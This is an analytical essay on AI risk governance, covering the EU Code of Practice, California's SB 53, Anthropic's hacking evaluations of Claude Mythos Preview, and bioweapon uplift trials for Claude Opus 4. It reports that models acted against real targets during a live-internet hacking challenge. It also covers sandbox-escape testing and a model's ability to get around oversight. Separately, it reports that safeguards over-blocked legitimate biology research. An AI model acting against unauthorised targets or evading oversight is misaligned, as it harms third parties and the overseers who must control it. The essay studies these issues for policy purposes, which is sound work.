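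The earlier steps consider all three sources of risk, but the tiers only have to include capabilities, so all four rows of the table could fall into the same tier. Context can still affect the decision, because the signatory must take into account everything it learned during the analysis. Capabilities are also easier to test, which is why the 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues argued for capability thresholds. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, was another vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

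Under the Code, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk and has to justify that limit to the AI Office.

### Whether the four named risks crowd out other harms

Signatories must do the most work on the four named risks, though there is often better evidence of present harm from other risks. Discrimination, sexual deepfakes and damage to mental health affect people now, while an AI-assisted pandemic is still a forecast. The legal definition adds to this imbalance because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Small, widely available models can make sexual deepfakes, so a signatory could argue that this risk falls outside the definition and drop it from the list.

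Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring signatories to consider the wider examples in Appendix 1.1 when they compile the list. The recitals, which set out the principles behind the chapter, also apply the precautionary principle to risks that science cannot yet fully assess. On this view, thin evidence is no reason to leave out a risk, because there might be no good evidence about an AI-assisted pandemic until one began.

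The recitals also say that other EU laws complement the chapter, and some of those laws deal with present harms more directly. Gao (2026) reported in *EU AI regulation enters the "substantive enforcement" stage*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that an amendment to the AI Act bans systems that generate explicit sexual content without the subject's consent from 2 December 2026. A ban is probably more useful against this harm than another risk assessment.

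These replies are weaker for harms that no other law clearly covers. A signatory must consider its chatbot's effect on public mental health, but can then conclude that the risk is not systemic. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights, because tests of a model's performance do not reveal them. The Code permits other criteria for these harms but does not supply any. On the other hand, the breach of Hugging Face has weakened the claim that hacking and loss of control are speculative.

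### Whether tests of a model miss harms in its use

The chapter covers companies that supply models, but much of the harm may occur in products that other companies build with them. For example, a landlord might use a model to rank tenants, a use its developer never tested. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often assess models early, while many harms emerge only after other companies have built the models into applications and deployed them at scale.

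A signatory to the Code must look beyond the model itself. Its assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software around the model and the computing power available to it (recital b). After release, the signatory must monitor the model, including in its own products, for signs that the risk has become unacceptable (Measure 3.5). It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

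That is a substantial reply for a company that runs its model on its own servers. It is weaker for downloadable models, because the developer cannot see how people use them. Monitoring also finds many harms only after they have begun.

Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. If that is right, the reporting system did not give Europe early warning. However, the breach came from an internal test and occurred before the AI Office could impose penalties.

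### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter may not apply to them because it covers only the few providers of the most advanced models. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

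The AI Office enforces the Act rather than the Code, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Office of Cyprus) explains that enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that refusing a request for information is an offence in itself. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

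There is little public evidence about compliance. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, described how the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had explained in July how its practices align with the Code.

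OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although Measure 4.1 requires them for all four named risks. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has met the requirement, because it may have given the AI Office tiers that it has not published. Signatories must provide their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk (Measure 10.2).

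### California's alternative

California's law relies more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they will reduce catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

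SB 53 requires a company to disclose its method, while the Code also prescribes the steps and names four risks that a signatory can't omit. California's approach makes it easier for a company to try a better method and lets the public compare frameworks directly, but a company can disclose a poor method and still comply. The law also excludes many of the harms to health and fundamental rights that the Code requires signatories to consider, because it counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

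*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check their claims. The report, published in November, says several basic questions about implementation are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It says California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

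The required level of detail matters most for identifying risks. If California accepts a framework that only promises to consult experts, readers won't learn which dangers the company considered and rejected, and officials will have little to verify.

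## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability that no threshold covered

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets capability thresholds only for the company's four priority threats, which concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. The policy does not explain why cyberattacks are not among them, although Anthropic publishes more about its priorities than most developers do. Yet in April 2026 the company withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, largely because of the model's skill at hacking.

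### Tests with known answers

To break into a program, an attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw that outsiders can misuse) and an exploit (code that uses the flaw). Anthropic had mostly used puzzles modelled on hacking contests to measure how well models find vulnerabilities and write exploits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model solved each of the 35 puzzles the company ran from Cybench, a public set, in all ten trials.

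CyberGym, a harder benchmark, uses 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, reproduced 67%.

The gap was far wider when the models had to write complete exploits. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, its maker, had fixed them. Anthropic then tested whether models could use those flaws to take control of part of the old version. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a success did not amount to breaking into a real user's computer. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

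Almost all of the 181 successful exploits relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

The two tests may give such different results because an exploit only works if every step does. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete all ten in about 0.6% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete them in about 35%. Its success rate per step has risen by half, but it produces working exploits nearly 60 times as often. A developer that tested only the separate steps could easily underestimate the improvement.

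### Searching for flaws that nobody knew about

Because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the benchmarks, Anthropic turned to an open-ended search. Testers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it work. A second copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

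Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

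A fixed test could not have produced these findings, because it needs an answer key and so can contain only flaws that someone has already found. A model may also have memorised those flaws. An open-ended search avoids both problems and has no maximum score.

Average scores can also mislead. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If a benchmark had tested only for that flaw and the model had found it once in a thousand tries, the model would have scored 0.1%. A developer might then have concluded that the model lacked the ability, even though an attacker who spent $20,000 on the same runs would have found the flaw.

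The results of a search are harder to check and compare. In April, more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not safely describe them and outsiders had to take most of the findings on trust. But security contractors independently reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that newly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 baseline in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

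Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the advance in finding flaws. An open-ended search is good evidence that an ability exists, but it is weak evidence of how much of that ability is new unless older models are given an equal budget.

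### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to fully control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

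The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In another external test described in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

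Mythos Preview at first failed to complete the institute's second simulation, which represents industrial control systems. Epoch AI explains that some early evaluations used a preliminary version of the model, and that the institute later reported three successes in ten attempts for the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. The later result came within two months and showed that the first was not an upper limit on the model's ability.

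### A release decision outside the policy

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. The Decoder reported about 50 participants. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block risky requests, because the partners needed the model to find flaws and test exploits.

The company's stated reason was that the same abilities that help defenders would also speed up attacks if widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) added in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but they worried that before then, attackers might find flaws faster than maintainers could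 repair them.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the model against all four threats in the policy and rated the catastrophic risk from each as low or very low. It said the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. The four threats alone would have given Anthropic little reason to hold the model back.

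The missing threshold also affects what Anthropic has to publish. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the policy required the company to publish its analysis within 30 days. In the July 2026 version of the policy, that rule applies to internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. A model that had improved only at hacking would not trigger the rule, however much it had improved.

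### From a test result to a threat model

For known biological weapons, Anthropic started with a threat model that described the people it was worried about, those with a basic technical education. It then tested how much a model would help with the work they would find difficult.

With Mythos Preview, much of the reasoning ran in the opposite direction, from a measured ability to the harm it might cause. Anthropic already knew that hacking was dangerous, and it had benchmarks for it and a team that tracked misuse. The tests showed that a model could now do most of the work of an attack, even for people without training. The company then had to work out who might use this ability, against what, and how long defenders would need to catch up. Its answer was detailed enough to justify restricting access, but it did not include an estimate of the total harm.

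A finding like this can quickly change a release decision without becoming a threshold. A threshold needs a level that testers can measure again with the next model, and a count of flaws that rises with spending isn't such a level. It also needs matching safeguards, which are difficult for hacking because a filter that stops attackers will often stop defenders too. The company may also not want to bind itself. Finally, the harm has to be serious enough for the framework, and cyberattacks probably didn't meet that condition.

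Anthropic revised its policy three times between the announcement and July and reworded two of its four thresholds, but did not add one for cyberattacks, so lack of time does not explain the omission.

### Whether cyberattacks belong in the policy

Anthropic gives no specific reason in the policy for leaving them out. It defines the catastrophic risks the policy covers as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave its monitoring of cyberattacks as an example of work on other risks.

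The argument is probably that cyberattacks are common and expensive but rarely kill many people, and that victims can usually restore their systems. This would fit Anthropic's criteria for priority threats, which give less weight to kinds of attack that have done limited damage in the past. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz took the reasoning to be that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough on its own. He said he understood this but found it "odd, even now, to exclude cyber risks", because in practice a company has to deal with them.

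The criteria make an exception where there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the historical pattern. Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview a "watershed moment for security", which sounds like such a reason. Anthropic could consistently reply that an upheaval in computer security would still fall well short of an existential threat, but that reply depends on an estimate of the worst plausible cyberattack, which the policy does not include.

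In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) gave governments a different list. It proposed a law that would make large developers assess four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. The two lists do not strictly contradict each other, because the proposal's definition of catastrophe, which is in line with California's, sets a much lower bar than the policy. But the proposal would also require regular risk reports that assess all four risks. Anthropic's next report, in August, had no chapter on cyberattacks and no rating for them, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

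Only the Responsible Scaling Policy has this gap. Anthropic signed the European Code, which requires it to define tiers for cyber offence, and it handles such legal duties in separate documents.

The Mythos Preview decision is the best evidence for Anthropic's approach, because the company took a costly precaution that no rule required. Mowshowitz thinks leading developers in general will treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it technically has not. The weakness is that outsiders cannot hold a company to a precaution it never promised. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without violating any threshold in its policy. A less cautious developer, or one facing more competition, might have done so.

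### How OpenAI classified its models

OpenAI does track cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. By these definitions, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have reached High. The case for Critical is weaker. The model found flaws in every major operating system and browser, but it failed in the up-to-date sandbox and was not tested against active defenders.

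Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic did not, but both companies held back a model because of its hacking ability.

The threshold made more difference before release, because OpenAI had to consider whether its own work on Astra could continue. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff began using it widely, but that review was about whether the model might damage the company's systems, and no cyber threshold required it. Critics could also compare OpenAI's conduct with its written rule. But the rule did not make OpenAI's models safe to test, as the breach of Hugging Face showed.

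Some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and went on sale without causing a disaster. Epoch AI found that some of the tests had used the weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview, and that others were too close to saturation to separate the two models. On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is therefore only weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone.

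### Changes since April

Anthropic has since relied on controlling access. In June 2026 it released Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. ai.rud.is reported that Mythos 5 is available by invitation, and that another product, Fable 5, is the same trained model with filters that block more requests. The two have the same underlying ability, so they differ in risk because of their filters and who can use them.

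Cyber risk also affected Anthropic's formal assessment indirectly. In July, the AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and live internet access. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets, and most of the actions came from Mythos 5. According to ai.rud.is, this was the main reason Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. That rating covers how models behave on their own, and Anthropic still had no rating for the risk of people using them for cyberattacks.

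Anthropic then increased its monitoring, tightened the security of its test environments and set conditions for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released. The tests it cites include the Firefox exercise, which has become one of Anthropic's regular benchmarks.

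Exploit tests cover only part of the danger, however. In September, Anthropic (2026) described real cases of misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from the previous nine months. It argued that the risk from AI is greater across the whole course of an attack, where criminals can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, than in the writing of exploits. A threshold based only on the ability that kept Mythos Preview off the market would miss much of this risk.

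## Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards because a biological risk could not be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help an amateur build a biological weapon. Anthropic had a capability threshold for biological weapons, though it had none for hacking when it tested Mythos Preview a year later. The test results did not settle whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under its ordinary safeguards.

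### The two tiers of safeguards

At the time, Anthropic sorted its protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels. Under ASL-2, the baseline, it relied mainly on usage rules and training its models to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI models that read a user's messages and the main model's replies and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and tightened its security against theft by non-state attackers.

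A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons significantly more than the tools available in 2023 could. Anthropic focused its own tests on biology and relied on government partners for the rest.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company chose the stricter tier before it had determined whether Opus 4 needed it. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved on biological proxy tasks, and after launching it Anthropic decided to apply the stricter safeguards early to its next most advanced model. This would let the company start fixing faults in the safeguards and be ready when they became compulsory. The tests of Opus 4 therefore supported a decision Anthropic had already made. Testing mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic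 relied on the results to leave that model in the lower tier.

### The planning trial

Anthropic measured uplift directly in a controlled trial. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while each of the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

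The control group scored 25% ± 13 on average. People given Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13, which Anthropic calculated as 2.53 times the control score. People given Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11, or 1.70 times. Anthropic's threat analysis had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the control score.

The control score was 25%, so the limit of 2.8 times that score is 70%. The range for Opus 4, 50% to 76%, includes this limit, while the range for Sonnet 4 stops at 53%. On these figures, Anthropic could not be confident that Opus 4 was below the limit, even though its average was.

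Anthropic does not define its ± figures. If they describe the spread among participants rather than the error in the average, the average for a group of nine would be uncertain by about ten points either way. The range for Opus 4 would then be 53% to 73%, which includes 70%.

The control score was also uncertain, because it came from an equally small group. If the true average for people with only the internet were 15%, which is within the control group's range, Sonnet 4's 42% would be exactly 2.8 times as high. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that Sonnet 4 was safely below the limit than that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did.

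Anthropic also set an upper bar of five times the control score, at which it expected significant additional risk. The control score was 25%, so no group could have reached the required 125%. The alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gap of 80 percentage points. With this control score, the trial could rule out a dangerous level of help, but it could not have shown that Opus 4 provided one.

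All the participants had critical failures in their plans. A plan can score 63% and still be useless if one essential step is wrong, so the score is not the chance of success. For the same reason, a score 2.53 times as high does not mean an attack is 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

### Expert probing and automated tests

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but both models made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some of Anthropic's other outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

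In the virology tasks, the model used tools to work alone through long design exercises related to obtaining a pathogen. Anthropic took a score below 0.5 to rule out the dangerous ability and a score above 0.8 to indicate it. Scores in between required more testing.

| Test | Anthropic's bars | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, relative to control | Acceptable up to 2.8 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
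| First virology task | Rule out below 0.5; indicate above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second virology task | Rule out below 0.5; indicate above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Deloitte's expert probing | No fixed bar | Substantially increased risk in some parts | Some improvement, too small to increase harm |

Opus 4 passed the upper bar on one virology task. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks, so neither score ruled out the ability. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the upper bar, but its own standard for ruling out the ability was stricter than that. Its case for Sonnet 4 depended on the planning trial, the experts' opinion and the model's similarity to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

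The evidence was also less varied than one might expect from the number of tests, because Deloitte graded the trial, did the probing, wrote the weapons questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its staff misjudged which steps are hardest for an attacker, the same mistake could have affected all four.

### The argument for ruling out a capability

Most of Anthropic's tests were what it called rule-out evaluations, in which a low enough score shows that a model is below a threshold. Such a score supports that conclusion only if three things are true:

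1. An attacker has to be able to do the tested task in order to cause the harm.
2. The test drew out the model's full ability at that task.
3. The threshold marks the level at which help becomes dangerous.

A test can be much easier than a real attack and still help rule out a danger, if the danger requires the ability being tested. An attacker needs a workable plan, so a model that is no use for planning gives little help. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are substantially weaker stand-ins for an attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. This makes a high score hard to interpret, but a low score is still evidence that the model would give an attacker little help.

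The more serious problem is that an attacker may not need help with the whole plan. Someone with most of the skills might lack only one, and a model could be excellent at that part but still get a mediocre overall score. Deloitte's staff found that Opus 4's abilities were uneven in this way. A low overall score is therefore more reliable evidence about complete beginners, who need help with every part, than about people with some training.

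The test may not have shown the model's full ability. Anthropic made a serious effort to draw it out by removing safeguards, supplying research tools and letting the models reason at length. But the participants received no guidance on using the tools and had only two days, whereas an attacker might have months to learn what the model does well.

The virology results also suggest that elicitation was incomplete. Anthropic tested versions without safety training so that refusals would not lower the scores, yet the finished versions scored higher on the first task. For Sonnet 4's planning trial, Anthropic used an earlier version that it thought was probably less capable than the released model. This was a significant weakness because the argument for Sonnet 4 required a test of its full ability. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the result to change its decision.

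**Is the threshold set at the right level?** Anthropic gave little public justification for the figure of 2.8. It said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. The threshold may have been too strict, because even the participants who scored well made critical errors and did not produce a workable plan. But a patient attacker could correct some of those errors, and it is hard to tell how many from plans that novices wrote in two days.

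At least one other threshold was clearly too low. Anthropic had set the threshold for a multiple-choice virology test at the average expert score of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it, and Anthropic still considered that model safe under ASL-2. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that most public tests of this type had saturated quickly, with models going from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it.

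When a model passes a bar and seems harmless, a developer can reasonably conclude that the bar was too low, but one that does this repeatedly could explain away a real danger. Anthropic recognised this problem in another of its biology tests, where it compared new models with old ones because it had no clear threshold. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small changes hide that a model has crossed an important line. Its comparison of Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same weakness.

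Ruling out the need for a safety level also requires defining that level. Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for the next tier, ASL-4, for Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The system card did describe one ASL-4 threat, substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, but called the work on it preliminary.

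### Acting on a risk that nobody has demonstrated

A test can fail to rule out a capability without showing that the model has it. This can happen because the model is close to the threshold, or because the test is too small or too crude to tell. Better evidence could place the model on either side of the threshold. In the planning trial, the best single estimate for Opus 4 was below the limit, so the most reasonable guess from that result alone was that the model was acceptable.

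Stricter safeguards can still make sense under this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. If it does, safeguards would prevent $5 billion of expected damage a year, and they cost $100 million a year either way. Their expected benefit is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million a year, so they are worth having even though the model is probably harmless. At a 1% chance, the expected benefit falls to $50 million, which is less than they cost. "We cannot rule it out" could describe either situation, so a developer that wants to justify expensive safeguards also needs to estimate the probability.

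Anthropic had good practical reasons to apply the stricter safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. It said that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, and people could have misused Opus 4 in the meantime. The classifiers covered a narrow subject, and Anthropic could switch them off if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Nobody could take back information that a user had already obtained. Some people do attempt biological misuse, which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

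One objection is that this standard rewards poor testing. A less precise trial leaves more uncertainty, so it can rule out the risk for fewer models, and the developer can look cautious without learning anything. The objection is stronger because Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can establish the absence of a dangerous capability. If they are right, a developer that insists on proof of absence would eventually have to restrict every capable model.

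The precaution can also become permanent by default. In May 2025, Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and said it might return the model to ASL-2. Nine months later, it still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed. Once the safeguards were in place, whether Opus 4 needed them no longer affected what the company had to do, so it had less reason to investigate.

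Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on legitimate researchers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched Fable 5, a later model, with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, but kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology. Researchers in those fields study how to prevent epidemics and poisonings, so the blocks may stop some useful work as well as harmful work.

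The case for acting was stronger for Opus 4 because its safeguards were narrower than Fable 5's, the model had exceeded the upper threshold on one virology task, and experts who questioned it were more worried than before. The decision about Sonnet 4 was reasonable as a judgement that the model probably added little risk, but it is harder to defend as a finding that the risk had been ruled out.

### Why good scores are hard to translate into real help

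In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave three reasons why it could not tell how much its models would help someone carry out a complex project lasting months. It does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into results. And Anthropic has to test its models on safe proxy tasks instead of the dangerous ones.

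The dispute over tacit knowledge probably matters most. If laboratory work depends heavily on skills that people learn only by practice, a model that writes excellent instructions removes only a minor obstacle. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers rely too much on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical work from a distance, but it involved chemistry rather than virology, and one success does not show how many others tried and failed.

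More than 50 experts discussed the problem at a meeting in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), warns against assuming that impressive answers will lead to real capability or that today's obstacles will last. It adds that the evidence is often old. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Researchers later ran laboratory trials with novices, which test the practical barrier more directly than any written plan can.

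### Cheaper tests for stronger models

After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. It used automated tests to compare capabilities and, as of February 2026, reserved the expensive planning trials for models below the frontier.

The reason to test the weaker models more thoroughly is that only their safeguards were in doubt. A new model that clearly outperforms Opus 4 gets ASL-3 whatever a trial would show, but a trial could determine whether ASL-2 is enough for a somewhat weaker model. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.76 on the first virology task and remained under ASL-2. That score is close to the 0.8 threshold and higher than Sonnet 4's original score, so a trial of such a model could change the decision.

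The practice is efficient for choosing between two tiers, but it leaves the size of the risk uncertain. In the February report, Anthropic had no planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and listed Opus 4's result instead. Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4 on automated tests. It scored 0.912 on the second virology task, where Opus 4 had scored 0.72, and beat the human baseline on all four parts of a general laboratory benchmark. Readers could see that Opus 4.6 belonged in the stricter tier, but not whether its users would write slightly better plans than Opus 4's users or much better ones.

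The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, so there was little from other developers to compare it with.

By September 2026 Anthropic's approach had changed. The Mythos 5.1 system card says that Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This nearly reverses the February rule, though the reasoning is similar. The open question in February was whether weaker models needed ASL-3, but by September Anthropic was also trying to determine whether its strongest models had reached a higher threshold, and trials were most useful for that.

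### The thresholds since July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Neither covers nuclear or radiological weapons, which Anthropic considers limited more by access to materials than by knowledge.

The threshold for known weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1, is close to the one it used for Opus 4, except that it specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for these models.

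The CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It concerns teams with far more resources, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons. This means the model would let the team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

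The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" such actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The change matters because a good assistant can help significantly without replacing a leading scientist. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said that the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers without safeguards. In August it said its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that a model with this ability fell below the old threshold.

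Critics can fairly say that Anthropic moved a threshold when a model was about to cross it. In Anthropic's defence, the new wording is more specific about who the attackers are and what they lack, and the company did not use it to avoid safeguards. It applied expanded biology restrictions to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 although it judged both to be below CB-2. But the policy did not require those restrictions or the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

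### Findings on later models

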